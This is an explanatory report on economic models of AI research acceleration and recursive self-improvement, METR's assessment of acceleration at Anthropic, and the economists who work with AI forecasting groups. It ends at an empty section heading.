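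Cunningham and colleagues then add data, chips for experiments and chips for running AI. The condition for acceleration stays the same, but the links can now weaken as some inputs become scarce. How quickly they would weaken depends on how well researchers can replace experiments, and Whitfill and Wu could not determine how well they can.

Another version separates the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the economy. AI could become extremely good at making training code faster without getting much better at running a business. Algorithmic progress would then accelerate without a similar acceleration in GDP growth.

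Even within AI research, AI will help with some parts more than others. If two steps of training each use half the computing power and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. However much that step improves, the total gain can't exceed a factor of 2. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the step that has improved less holds it back. The developers of Paradigm's *RSI Simulator*, a web game that draws on the paper, also think spurts are likely if compute remains scarce.

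The last version adds the economic loop from Davidson and his co-authors' model, with data as well as chips among the things it funds. The money can come from a country's GDP or a single company's revenue, so the loop could matter inside one company long before it showed up in national statistics. But estimating it requires five more elasticities, and investors still fund most of AI companies' spending. Cunningham and colleagues leave the loop out of their estimate, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to act more slowly.

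### The estimate

Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1. They say that estimating this product and tracking it over time is arguably the most important empirical task in judging whether an acceleration will occur.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Value in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by growth rate of research effort | 1 |
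| Response of research effort to AI ability | Extra research effort for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Unknown |
| Response of AI ability to better algorithms | Points gained when effective compute rises 2.7-fold | 6.5 |

The return to research, which Forethought calls r, equals 1 here because the paper assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. The value of 6.5 comes from comparing AI models' scores with their training compute, and it means that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points.

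With a return of 1, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms must raise research effort by 1 per cent to keep the loop going. That improvement adds only 0.065 points to the index, so research effort must rise by about 15 per cent for each point, or double every 4.5 points.

To test whether the product of the three quantities reaches 1, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with AI. Going from no speedup to a fourfold one is two doublings over 16 points, or about 9 per cent per point. The product is then about 0.56, and the uplift would have had to be nearly twelvefold for it to reach 1.

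The paper concludes that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration but seems to be strengthening. It describes the fourfold uplift as very likely an overestimate. The uplift also applies to people's work, which is only one research input. Both points suggest that the true product was lower than 0.56 over that period.

The paper also lists a newer estimate, by Epoch AI's Anson Ho, that algorithms across the whole of AI development improve tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, which the same 9 per cent would exceed. But research effort has probably also grown faster, which lowers the return. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

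An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the uplift reached 2 over the first 12 points and then doubled over the last four, the loop would already have passed the threshold by the end of the period. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The paper also describes a way to estimate the unknown response without surveys. One extra point on the index is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more compute for running AI. Multiplying that percentage by the share of its research budget that a company spends on running AI gives the response. If the figure is 30 per cent, the company would have to spend about half of its budget on running AI for the loop to sustain itself. If it is 15 per cent, even the whole budget would barely be enough. The 15 to 30 per cent range comes from a 2023 study of older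 models, and no company publishes its share. The authors ask AI companies to publish this share, along with the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the proportion of technical advances that come from AI.

The estimate also assumes that better algorithms help equally at any scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, AI ability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If compute and algorithmic quality are both 10, ability is 100. Doubling algorithmic quality alone leaves it at 100, while doubling both raises it to 400. Self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips would then stall. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were building large runs, and with a fixed stock they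 might look for different ones.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham works out one possible bottleneck in a separate note with Manish Shetty, also of METR. In Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, improvements to an algorithm are apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but AI agents can reach only those below a certain height, which they pick quickly and cheaply. If the agents can reach a share λ of the apples, the share left on the tree is

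λ × e^(−people's effort − agents' effort) + (1 − λ) × e^(−people's effort)

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose the tree holds 100 apples and a team of people picks half of what remains each month. An agent can reach 60 apples, and each run takes a day and picks 90 per cent of the reachable apples still on the tree. The first run picks 54 apples, which would have taken the team about 34 days. The second picks about 5, which would have taken the team about five more days. Further runs find almost nothing, and all the runs together are never worth more than 1.3 months of the team's work.

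A company that measured only the first day would conclude that the agent works more than 30 times as fast as the team, but over a year the agent puts the project at most 1.3 months ahead, a speed-up of about 11 per cent. Adding up the team's and the agent's separate contributions also overstates what they achieve together. In the first month, the team alone would pick 50 of the tree's 100 apples and a single run of the agent would pick 54, but together they would pick 77 rather than 104.

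Most earlier models describe progress with a single number, such as software efficiency. AI in these models either makes people faster or adds to the number of researchers, so progress stays faster for as long as the AI is in use. In the apple-picking model, each new agent brings a one-off jump. An agent that could reach 80 apples would add one more month's worth of work. Progress sustains itself only if the apples picked by one generation let the next reach an even larger number of new ones. If every 10 new apples let the next agent reach 8 more, the gains shrink with each generation and add up to 50 apples. If they let it reach 12 more, the gains keep growing until the supply of apples thins out.

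Cunningham and Shetty take much of their evidence from a public competition to train a small language model, GPT-2, as quickly as possible. Contestants have set 77 records since May 2024, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Muon, a new training method that people devised, reduced the time by 21 per cent, while two contributions from AI systems saved about 1 per cent each. In a METR experiment on the same problem in July 2026, described in an appendix to the self-improvement paper, agents made cheap progress at first, then stalled after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept making progress, at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up.

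The model is more useful as a warning about measurement than as a forecast. It leaves out the help agents give people, which Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge may matter more now. It also can't predict how difficult the improvements found by the next generation of agents will be. The note puts an agent's contribution to an already optimised algorithm at a week of professional work in one place and a month in another. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within about three years. If he is right, agents could suddenly become able to find most of the possible improvements.

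### What the companies measure

AI companies publish figures on AI's part in their research that measure different things. Some measure how much work AI does. The Greek news site InfoCom (2026), in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, reports that Anthropic said that by August 2026 its systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only general direction from people, up from 1 per cent in March. Anthropic notes that its own models did the rating. OpenAI reported in September that its systems regularly completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Neither report shows how much faster research went, since a company might hand over work that was never holding it back.

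Anthropic's developers merged about eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before coding agents. The company said this "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder. METR (2026) used the figure to estimate the gain in research output. If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and the researcher's other work goes no faster, eight times the code means 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the research. If AI speeds up mostly unimportant code, the result is between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI writes longer code, the gain is smaller still.

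The fourfold uplift comes from a survey in which 130 Anthropic employees estimated their own gains. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier survey cited in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that it provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised that survey's sample size and framing, and said its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In METR's survey of technical workers (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

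Controlled trials have given much lower figures than surveys. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that the same developers finished 18 per cent sooner with AI, but the margin of error included no effect. Trials are better than surveys at separating the effect of AI from people's impressions of it, although the selection of developers and tasks probably hid the largest gains in the later trial.

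### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence came in November 2026, after the economists had written their September version. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers with access to internal data examined how fast Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, were improving. Over 11 weeks, they also interviewed about 15 employees.

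According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The tests mostly have clear right answers, so they may reflect the narrow abilities in the economists' model more than the broad ones.

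Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify, but defended them by saying the details could help other companies go faster.

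Small differences in these estimates matter because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace as an early warning. In August, the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. METR's reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

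A doubling of the pace is consistent with a feedback loop that can't sustain itself. In the economists' equations, if the loop has a strength of 0.56, a gain of 1 leads to a further gain of 0.56, then 0.31, and so on, for a total of about 2.3. If staff and chips keep growing at their usual rates, progress ends up about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without the loop, and stays at that pace. METR's figure of 1.9 would imply a strength of just under one half if the loop had already had its full effect. Because the effect takes time to build up, the actual strength could be higher.

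METR also reported that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a twelvefold gain would meet the economists' condition only if the new model scored no more than about 16 points higher, a level Claude Opus 4.8 had already reached. The figures of 12 and 1.9 are far apart but do not contradict each other, because faster staff still share a limited number of chips for experiments and duplicate some of one another's work, and part of the growth in AI ability comes from larger training runs, which their speed does not affect.

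### Ramez Naam's estimate

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from September 2026, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, whereas the economists' figure of 0.56 implies only about 1.8 times. In their formula, Naam's range corresponds to an overall research uplift of about 1.3 to 1.6 across the same 16 points, instead of 4. That is not far from the results of measurements more careful than a staff survey, so his estimate was reasonable for the period before METR's assessment.

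Naam also argued that AI could automate only short stretches of research and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. Later evidence has weakened the second argument. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone left room for doubt about whether progress had sped up, but the scores of Anthropic's internal models did not. Naam may still be right that the loop is well below the threshold, because METR measured how fast AI was improving, not whether the improvement would keep speeding up with a fixed supply of chips and researchers.

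## Economists hired by AI forecasting groups

Most economists who have worked on the forecasting groups' models kept a university job and took part as co-authors or affiliates. Cunningham and Whitfill are exceptions, since both work for METR. Unlike a co-author, who is responsible for one paper, an employee can influence a group's choice of topics for years.

### Epoch AI looks for an economist

Epoch AI seems to have begun in 2022 without a professional economist. When it introduced its seven founders, it listed economics among their backgrounds, but most of the biographies that give a field of study mention mathematics, computer science or physics. Tamay Besiroglu, who studied the economics of computing and had worked at MIT's Future Tech Lab, came closest to being an economist. Tom Davidson and Neil Thompson, who leads the MIT group, advised the new organisation.

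Epoch AI advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum for a researcher on the economics of AI, mainly to build models of automation and growth, including the integrated assessment model that became GATE. Other suggested projects were to study how chipmakers divide chips among competing AI companies, how those companies split computing power between training and inference, and how rapid automation would affect jobs and wages. GATE models the split between training and inference but not wages, which the last project would have covered.

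Epoch AI advertised a post that would report to Besiroglu and produce two to four leading reports a year. Applicants needed extensive experience of economic theory and research, and articles in economics journals were a bonus. The salary was $110,000 to $150,000, compared with $60,000 to $80,000 for the posts Epoch AI planned in 2022. The advertisement must date from before April 2025, when Besiroglu left, and it is unclear who, if anyone, took the job.

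Andrei Potlogea of the University of Edinburgh, the second author of the GATE paper, was the economist most visibly involved in the model. He also wrote the essay on its results with Anson Ho, one of Epoch AI's founders. Another economist, Phil Trammell, now lists both Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and Epoch AI as affiliations. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites his July 2026 report for Epoch AI, in which he argues that limits on doing research in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI has taken over the research.

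Epoch AI no longer seems to be looking for economists in particular. In late 2026, its *Join us in understanding the path of AI* listed openings for general researchers, a cybersecurity engineer and a producer of short videos, but none for an economist.

### Staff posts, affiliations and co-authorship

| When | Economist | Home or previous employer | Work with the group | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
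| March 2025 | Andrei Potlogea | University of Edinburgh | GATE, for Epoch AI | Co-author |
| April 2025 to May 2026 | Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden, Anton Korinek | Universities (Halperin and Korinek at Virginia) | Growth model with Davidson of Forethought | Co-authors |
| 2025 | Tom Cunningham | Previously OpenAI | Measurement and models of AI progress at METR | Staff |
| Between August 2025 and July 2026 | Parker Whitfill | Previously MIT | Models of AI research at METR | Staff |
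| By July 2026 | Phil Trammell | Stanford | Report for Epoch AI | Affiliate with a Stanford post |
| By July 2026 | Trammell, Halperin and five other academics | Six universities | Elasticity Institute | Affiliates with university posts |

Whitfill listed his affiliation as MIT in an August 2025 paper with Cheryl Wu and as METR in a July 2026 paper. Wu stayed at Yale and joined the Elasticity Institute as an affiliate.

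The institute's founding date is uncertain. It published the paper on recursive self-improvement in July 2026, and the following month Paradigm called it "recently-formed". Besides Cunningham and Whitfill, its known members are Halperin, Trammell and Wu, Lukas Althoff of Stanford, Brian Jabarian of Carnegie Mellon, Andrew Koh of Columbia and Arjun Ramani of MIT. It may have other members, since this list comes from the byline of a single paper. Cunningham and colleagues thank METR for funding and administrative help, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, for hosting them.

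The institute is a cheap way for METR to get part of the time of economists who would not leave a university. Their careers still depend on departments and journals, which should make them freer to disagree with METR than its employees are, but also means that METR can't direct their work. The institute's budget and whether its members are paid do not appear to be public.

Forethought's arrangements with economists are looser still. Its website lists affiliates and visiting scholars separately from staff, but the economists who contributed most to its published models were co-authors. Houlden worked with Davidson on the simulation of a software intelligence explosion, then joined Halperin and Korinek on the growth model. The Forecasting Research Institute also worked with outsiders from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Yale and Stanford on the survey study in *Forecasting the Economic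 Effects of AI*.

The groups largely share the same few economists. Halperin has written with both Davidson and Cunningham. Whitfill wrote with Ho of Epoch AI in 2025, and Ho, Houlden and Korinek all commented on the Elasticity Institute's paper. Agreement between a Forethought paper and a METR paper is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between papers by unconnected economists would be.

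### Why the groups want economists

In a note published by METR (2026) on the institute's paper, Whitfill and Cunningham explain that METR's priority is to assess the risks of frontier AI, which depend partly on how capable future systems will be. Models of AI research help with this by predicting whether progress will speed up. They add that METR is also interested in reasons progress might slow down, such as slower growth in training compute. METR reviews these notes less than its research posts, and they do not necessarily represent its view as an organisation.

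Cunningham had made a broader case before the institute's paper. In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) listed recurring themes of an AI conference, including the need for more forecasts of economic effects, more theory and measurement of what AI can do, and more bottom-up models of how its abilities grow. His work at METR fits that list closely. His staff profile there mentions time horizons, benchmark analysis and models of recursive self-improvement. He is an unusual recruit from academic economics because he left his assistant professorship in Stockholm in 2015. According to his CV, he then worked at Facebook and Twitter before joining OpenAI in 2023.

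Hiring economists has most clearly affected METR's publications in how they measure productivity. Cunningham and Whitfill distinguish between how much AI speeds up people's old tasks, how much it speeds up the tasks they now choose to do, and how much more value they produce, as described in Windfall Trust's *Mismeasuring productivity and agents*. People with a fast coding assistant may write programs they would not have bothered with before, so a large speed-up on those programs can add little value. METR's 2026 survey of technical workers also measured speed and value separately, and the gain in value was much smaller than the gain in speed.

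The philosopher Toby Ord objected to the assumptions that Cunningham and Whitfill's argument made about utility functions (formulas for how much people value what they get). They accepted that the assumptions were simple but said the main point held under broader ones. Such exchanges are ordinary in economics, but this one at least shows that outsiders can now criticise METR's reasoning about productivity line by line. METR ran its productivity trial with open-source developers in early 2025, when Cunningham was probably still at OpenAI, so the economists seem to have refined a question that METR was already asking.

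At Forethought, co-authorship instead changed the likely readership. Forethought published its probabilities for three feedback loops in a rough research note, while the growth model that Davidson wrote with three economists became a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, which macroeconomists were much more likely to read.

Cunningham has also connected METR with the wider profession. In July 2026 he organised a public statement with Korinek, Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, urging economists and governments to prepare for AI. More than 200 people signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). One of the laureates was Daron Acemoglu, whose estimates of AI's effect on productivity are modest, so signing did not require agreement with METR's or Forethought's models.

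### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

In April 2025, a month after GATE came out, three of its authors, Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, left Epoch AI and founded Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces where developers can train and test AI on office work, as a step towards automating all labour.

The announcement angered many people who worry about the risks of AI. Epoch AI had presented itself as a neutral source of evidence, and much of its money came from donors who wanted to reduce those risks. Critics asked whether its research had helped make AI more capable. The founders replied that automating work would create enormous wealth, and that people could benefit from it even if their wages fell.

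The founders' new business interests are a reason to look closely at GATE's many default inputs that rest on judgement, which anyone can change. These interests do not make the equations wrong. GATE's planner spends trillions of dollars more on AI than investors do, a convenient finding for people about to start a company that serves AI developers. However, Erdil and Besiroglu still put explosive growth about two decades away, later than many AI forecasters did.

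Epoch AI lost GATE's first author and its own associate director, who was to supervise the economist it had advertised for. Potlogea and Ho published their essay explaining GATE's strange results two months later.

### Competition from AI companies and universities

OpenAI made Ronnie Chatterji of Duke University its chief economist in 2024. Cunningham moved from OpenAI's data science team to economic research the same year, and the two wrote a paper with Zoe Hitzig and others on how people use ChatGPT. By March 2026, Cunningham was at METR and Hitzig had joined Anthropic. According to Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026), Chatterji works alongside Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised Barack Obama.

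Anton Korinek joined Anthropic's economic research team in March 2026, according to CNA's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action*. He is on leave from the University of Virginia, and NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* gives his title as head of transformative AI economic studies. In February 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, had announced a $109,564 grant for his research at Virginia. By November 2025 he was on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, according to *The AI Economy and You* (Frazier, Chandar and colleagues, 2025). The NBER version of his paper with Davidson came out two months after he joined the company.

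Korinek was one of the first recruits to the Anthropic Institute, an internal think tank. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*, it opened with about 30 people from three existing research teams, one of them in economics. Charles Jones, whose growth theory underlies most of the forecasting groups' models, joined later. Google DeepMind hired Alex Imas of the University of Chicago as director of AGI economics. AGI here means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Imas doubts that AI will soon bring double-digit growth.

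AI companies have an advantage in hiring economists because they pay more. Even fairly junior economists can earn $300,000 a year or more at an AI company, according to *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, an Economist article that the Hindustan Times reprinted in June 2026. That is two to nearly three times what Epoch AI offered. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* puts median salaries for American professors of economics, philosophy and political science at between $80,000 and $124,000, so Epoch AI could compete with universities on salary but not with Anthropic. The companies also have internal data that no forecasting group can buy, which matters a great deal to people studying how fast AI is speeding up research.

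A forecasting group can offer economists more freedom to publish than an AI company. According to The Economist, Cunningham left OpenAI after reportedly growing frustrated with limits on what he could publish. More broadly, Ufuk Akcigit of the University of Chicago and colleagues found that AI researchers who move permanently from universities to companies write fewer papers and produce more patents. Economists may not follow the same pattern, since their employers gain less from patenting their work and may want them to publish. But Acemoglu told MIT Technology Review that he hoped AI companies did not want economists only to promote the companies' views or add to the hype.

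Companies can also support economists without employing them. The programme described in Google's *AI and economy researchers* gives each academic $100,000 to use without restriction, along with computing power and early access to new models. One recipient, Jabarian, is also among the nine economists in METR's institute. He can choose his own research questions, but his papers on AI companies should still disclose the grant.

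Universities compete for economists too, although AI is still a minor subject in most economics departments. According to the same Economist article, even in 2024 the NBER issued more papers on covid than on AI. But some universities have far larger groups than any forecasting organisation. Thompson said at a Brookings event (2026) that his MIT group had about 110 researchers, roughly half of them economists. Koh went straight from MIT's economics department, which listed him in its *Job Market Candidates 2025-2026*, to a post at Columbia. Halperin helps manage a fellowship in the economics of AI, funded by the payments company Stripe, and discusses it in Justified Posteriors' *Basil Halperin*.

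By The Economist's rough count, a few dozen economists have taken jobs at the large AI companies. There seems to be no comparable count for forecasting groups, and any total would depend on whether it included affiliates and co-authors. Only two of the economists in the table above moved to a forecasting group as staff, both to METR. Smaller appointments may have gone unannounced, but the number hired by forecasting groups is probably well below the roughly 55 economists in Thompson's group.

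## How these models differ from academic macroeconomics

The best-known academic estimate of AI's effect on the economy uses a single formula. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT added up the costs AI would save over ten years and concluded that it would raise total factor productivity (TFP) by less than 1 per cent in total. The same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got a gain ten times as large. The forecasting groups' models differ from both, but their economic theory differs less than the gap between their results and the academic ones suggests.

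### One formula, two answers

The formula relies on Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978. If an economy spends 10 per cent of its resources on a task and the task becomes a fifth cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with about 2 per cent fewer resources, so productivity rises by about 2 per cent. For AI, the calculation is:

TFP gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × average cost saving × labour's share of costs

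A task is exposed if AI could do it or help with it. The last term converts a saving on labour into a saving on everything the economy uses. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the two sets of inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Share of those worth automating | 23 per cent | 50 per cent |
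| Average cost saving | 27 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Labour's share of costs, adjusted for exposure | 53.5 per cent | 57 per cent |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66 per cent | 6.8 per cent |

With Acemoglu's first two inputs, AI takes on 4.6 per cent of tasks. A 27 per cent saving on those tasks cuts labour costs by about 1.2 per cent, and since labour makes up 53.5 per cent of costs, productivity rises by 0.66 per cent, or 0.07 percentage points a year. With Aghion and Bunel's inputs, AI takes on 30 per cent of tasks and cuts labour costs by 12 per cent, which adds 0.68 points a year to productivity growth.

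Exposure explains more of the gap than any other input. Changing only exposure in Acemoglu's calculation raises his result from 0.66 to 2 per cent. Changing only the share worth automating raises it to 1.4 per cent, and changing only the cost saving raises it to 1 per cent.

The formula would not produce explosive growth with any plausible inputs. Even if AI could do every task at no cost, using Aghion and Bunel's labour share would give a gain of 57 per cent, or about 4.6 per cent a year for ten years. This is because the formula values each saving at what the economy spends on the task today, which is accurate only for small changes. If AI took over a fifth of people's work at no cost in an economy where labour's share is 65 per cent, the formula would give a gain of 13 per cent. With capital fixed, GATE's production function would give about 45 per cent, because people move to the remaining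 tasks and machines do far more of the automated work than people did. The two methods nearly agree when AI automates only a few per cent of tasks and the savings are modest.

### Where the forecasting groups depart from it

Davidson's takeoff model and GATE calculate what AI can do from effective compute, so growth can accelerate when extra output pays for chips that automate more tasks. Acemoglu's calculation treats what AI can do as a fixed number. Growth cannot accelerate this way in his calculation, because an economy that AI has made richer automates no more tasks than it otherwise would.

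Trammell and Korinek note that both academic papers focus on production rather than research. They attribute this partly to economists understanding production better, and partly to machines having mostly replaced low-skilled work in the past. AI may break that pattern. Acemoglu took his exposure figures from ratings of which tasks language models could do, and scientists and researchers ranked first among the 11 groups of occupations rated.

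The forecasting groups' most important assumption is that AI will eventually be able to do every task, or at least every cognitive one. The survey argues that people have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, so machines that matched all of them could also do any new job people might invent. But new kinds of work keep appearing, often more complex than the old ones, so the share of today's tasks that AI can do overstates how close it is to doing every task. Acemoglu's estimate covers only ten years, so it doesn't depend on whether AI will eventually be able to do every task.

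Acemoglu's formula also has no investors. It gives a productivity gain, and any response of capital is calculated separately afterwards. In GATE, the planner spends trillions of dollars on AI today because full automation would bring such large returns later. A belief about the 2030s therefore changes output in the 2020s, and an error in that belief affects the whole simulation from its first year.

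The models also differ in where their inputs come from. Acemoglu's inputs describe AI that existed when he wrote, so other researchers can check them, but they may be a poor guide to the AI of 2034. The forecasting groups model an economy in which AI does most of the work. No data cover such an economy, so they rely on analogies with brains, extrapolated trends and expert judgement.

| Model | What AI can do | How far automation goes | Investment | Period | Source of the main inputs |
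|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu; Aghion and Bunel (2024) | Fixed in advance | 4.6 and 30 per cent of tasks | Outside the formula | Ten years | Estimates for existing AI |
| Davidson (2023) | Rises with effective compute | All cognitive tasks | Follows a rule | Until full automation | Brain comparisons, trends, judgement |
| GATE (2025) | Rises with effective compute | All tasks | Chosen by a planner | Decades, past full automation | Trends, brain comparisons, economic studies |
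| Forethought's software model (2025) | Rises with software research | All AI research, from the start | None, chips are fixed | Until software nears its limits | Past returns to research, judgement |
| AI Futures Project (2025) | Rises with effective compute | All AI research | Projected in advance | Until superintelligence | METR's time horizons, judgement |
| Davidson, Halperin and co-authors (2026) | Share of tasks set by the user | Any share | Constant share of output | Long run | Past returns to research |
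| Anthropic Institute (2026) | Set for each scenario | 4, 12 or 30 per cent of tasks | Responds to the return on capital | Until 2030 | Labour statistics, AI usage data, scenario assumptions |

### Explosive growth in academic theory

Academic economists also have models in which growth explodes. Trammell and Korinek organise their survey around two regularities that Nicholas Kaldor described in 1957, namely that output per person grows at a steady rate and that workers receive a roughly constant share of income. Both end, in nearly every standard model, once machines can replace people easily enough in production. The simplest version is

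Y = A × K + B × L

where K is machines, L is people and A is how many new machines a machine can build in a year. If A is 1 and the economy saves 30 per cent of output, the stock of machines grows by about 30 per cent a year before wear, and the output that people produce becomes a negligible part of the total. If A also rises, growth accelerates.

Full automation can become profitable even if machines don't improve. Suppose a robot could do any job, but at a cost of $5 million a year, a hundred times a wage of $50,000. If wages grew by 2 per cent a year and the robot's cost stayed the same, the robot would cost no more than a worker after about 230 years. The survey concludes that full automation will probably become profitable at some point if it is possible at any price. This is a strong claim about the long run, but it is almost no help in predicting when automation will happen, which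 is what the forecasting groups want to know.

Natural resources would still allow fast growth under full automation, because their owners receive less than 5 per cent of income. With a 5 per cent share and fully automated production, each percentage point of annual TFP growth supports about 20 points of annual output growth in the long run, compared with about 1.5 points when machines receive a third of income and workers receive the rest. Output growth of 20 per cent a year would be more than ten times the current rate in rich countries, but below the forecasting groups' threshold of 30 per cent.

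GATE's economy is a textbook model. Its planner chooses between consuming and investing, a problem economists have studied since the 1920s. Its treatment of tasks comes from a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, and its research equation comes from Charles Jones's 1995 work. GATE's unusual part is the module that converts computing power into automated tasks, which contains most of the disputed numbers.

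However, the forecasting groups have used only part of the theory. In some academic models, a company does research because it can profit from an invention until a better one replaces it. If automated research produced replacements too quickly, no invention would earn back its cost, so companies would do less research. The survey describes one such model in which automating part of research lowers growth. In other models, research has to happen in sequence, so adding researchers can raise growth only up to a limit.

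Trammell and Korinek give no probabilities. They report that the signs economists would expect before a growth explosion were missing when they wrote. Growth was not rising, and computers' share of the capital stock was not increasing rapidly. They also point out that a takeoff driven by AI research would barely show up in economic statistics beforehand, so the missing signs don't rule it out. They are right, but this also means that ordinary economic data can't provide much evidence for this scenario until it is under way.

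### What Trammell thinks the models get wrong

Philip Trammell, whom the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced in 2026 as head of economics at Epoch AI, knows both kinds of model well. On Epoch AI's podcast, he argued that work on AI and growth had relied too heavily on Jones's semi-endogenous model, in which only a shortage of researchers limits technological progress. If he has to choose, he finds Jones's model closer to the truth than models in which profits are short-lived. But he sees the pattern those models describe in the AI industry, where each company loses its lead as soon as a competitor releases something better.

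Trammell objects more strongly that the Jones model puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. If progress rises with the square root of research effort, 10,000 times as many researchers make progress 100 times as fast, and a million times as many make it 1,000 times as fast. He doubts this because engineers can improve an assembly line only so much in five minutes, however many of them work on it.

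This doesn't necessarily make the forecasts too high. Trammell thinks the limit exists because human brains communicate slowly, so it is hard to divide a large project among many people who each understand only a small part. AI systems could be single minds several times larger than today's, which might relieve a limit that has always slowed research. The Jones model could therefore be wrong in either direction, and he does not consider it a reliable upper or lower bound. This suggests that Forethought's estimates, which extrapolate from growing teams of human researchers to enormous numbers of digital ones, should have wider ranges than those published.

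His next criticism concerns GDP itself. He imagines an economy in which people can consume only horses. Any sensible index of consumption doubles when the number of horses doubles, so with enough horses it passes the figure for a middle-class American today. Yet most people would prefer the American's life to any number of horses. Economic growth includes both more of the same goods and new kinds of goods, and a single number can't show how much of each there is, so readers can't work out from a forecast of 30 per cent growth how much better off people would be. This applies to academic models too, but it matters more when the predicted growth is many times higher than any in the historical record.

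Trammell also doubts that work divides neatly into tasks. Zeira's model appeared about a year after the American government first published its detailed database of occupational tasks, and Trammell suspects that different data would have led economists to a different model. He gives an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, one of the researchers behind the exposure ratings that Acemoglu used. Mishkin had to email Trammell about the weaknesses of task models and then discuss them with him on a video call. AI could have written the email faster, but she would then have had to learn its choice of words before the call, so writing it herself was quicker. An economist who counted tasks would have predicted that AI doubled her productivity, but it would not have made her more productive.

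If many jobs are like this, growth from AI will come later and more suddenly than task models predict, because companies gain little until AI can do a whole chain of linked tasks. Davidson made a similar argument in 2023 for a short takeoff. The example is a bigger problem for Acemoglu's formula, which counts savings on each exposed task separately and so would overstate early gains. However, one person's email is thin evidence of how common such links are.

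### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

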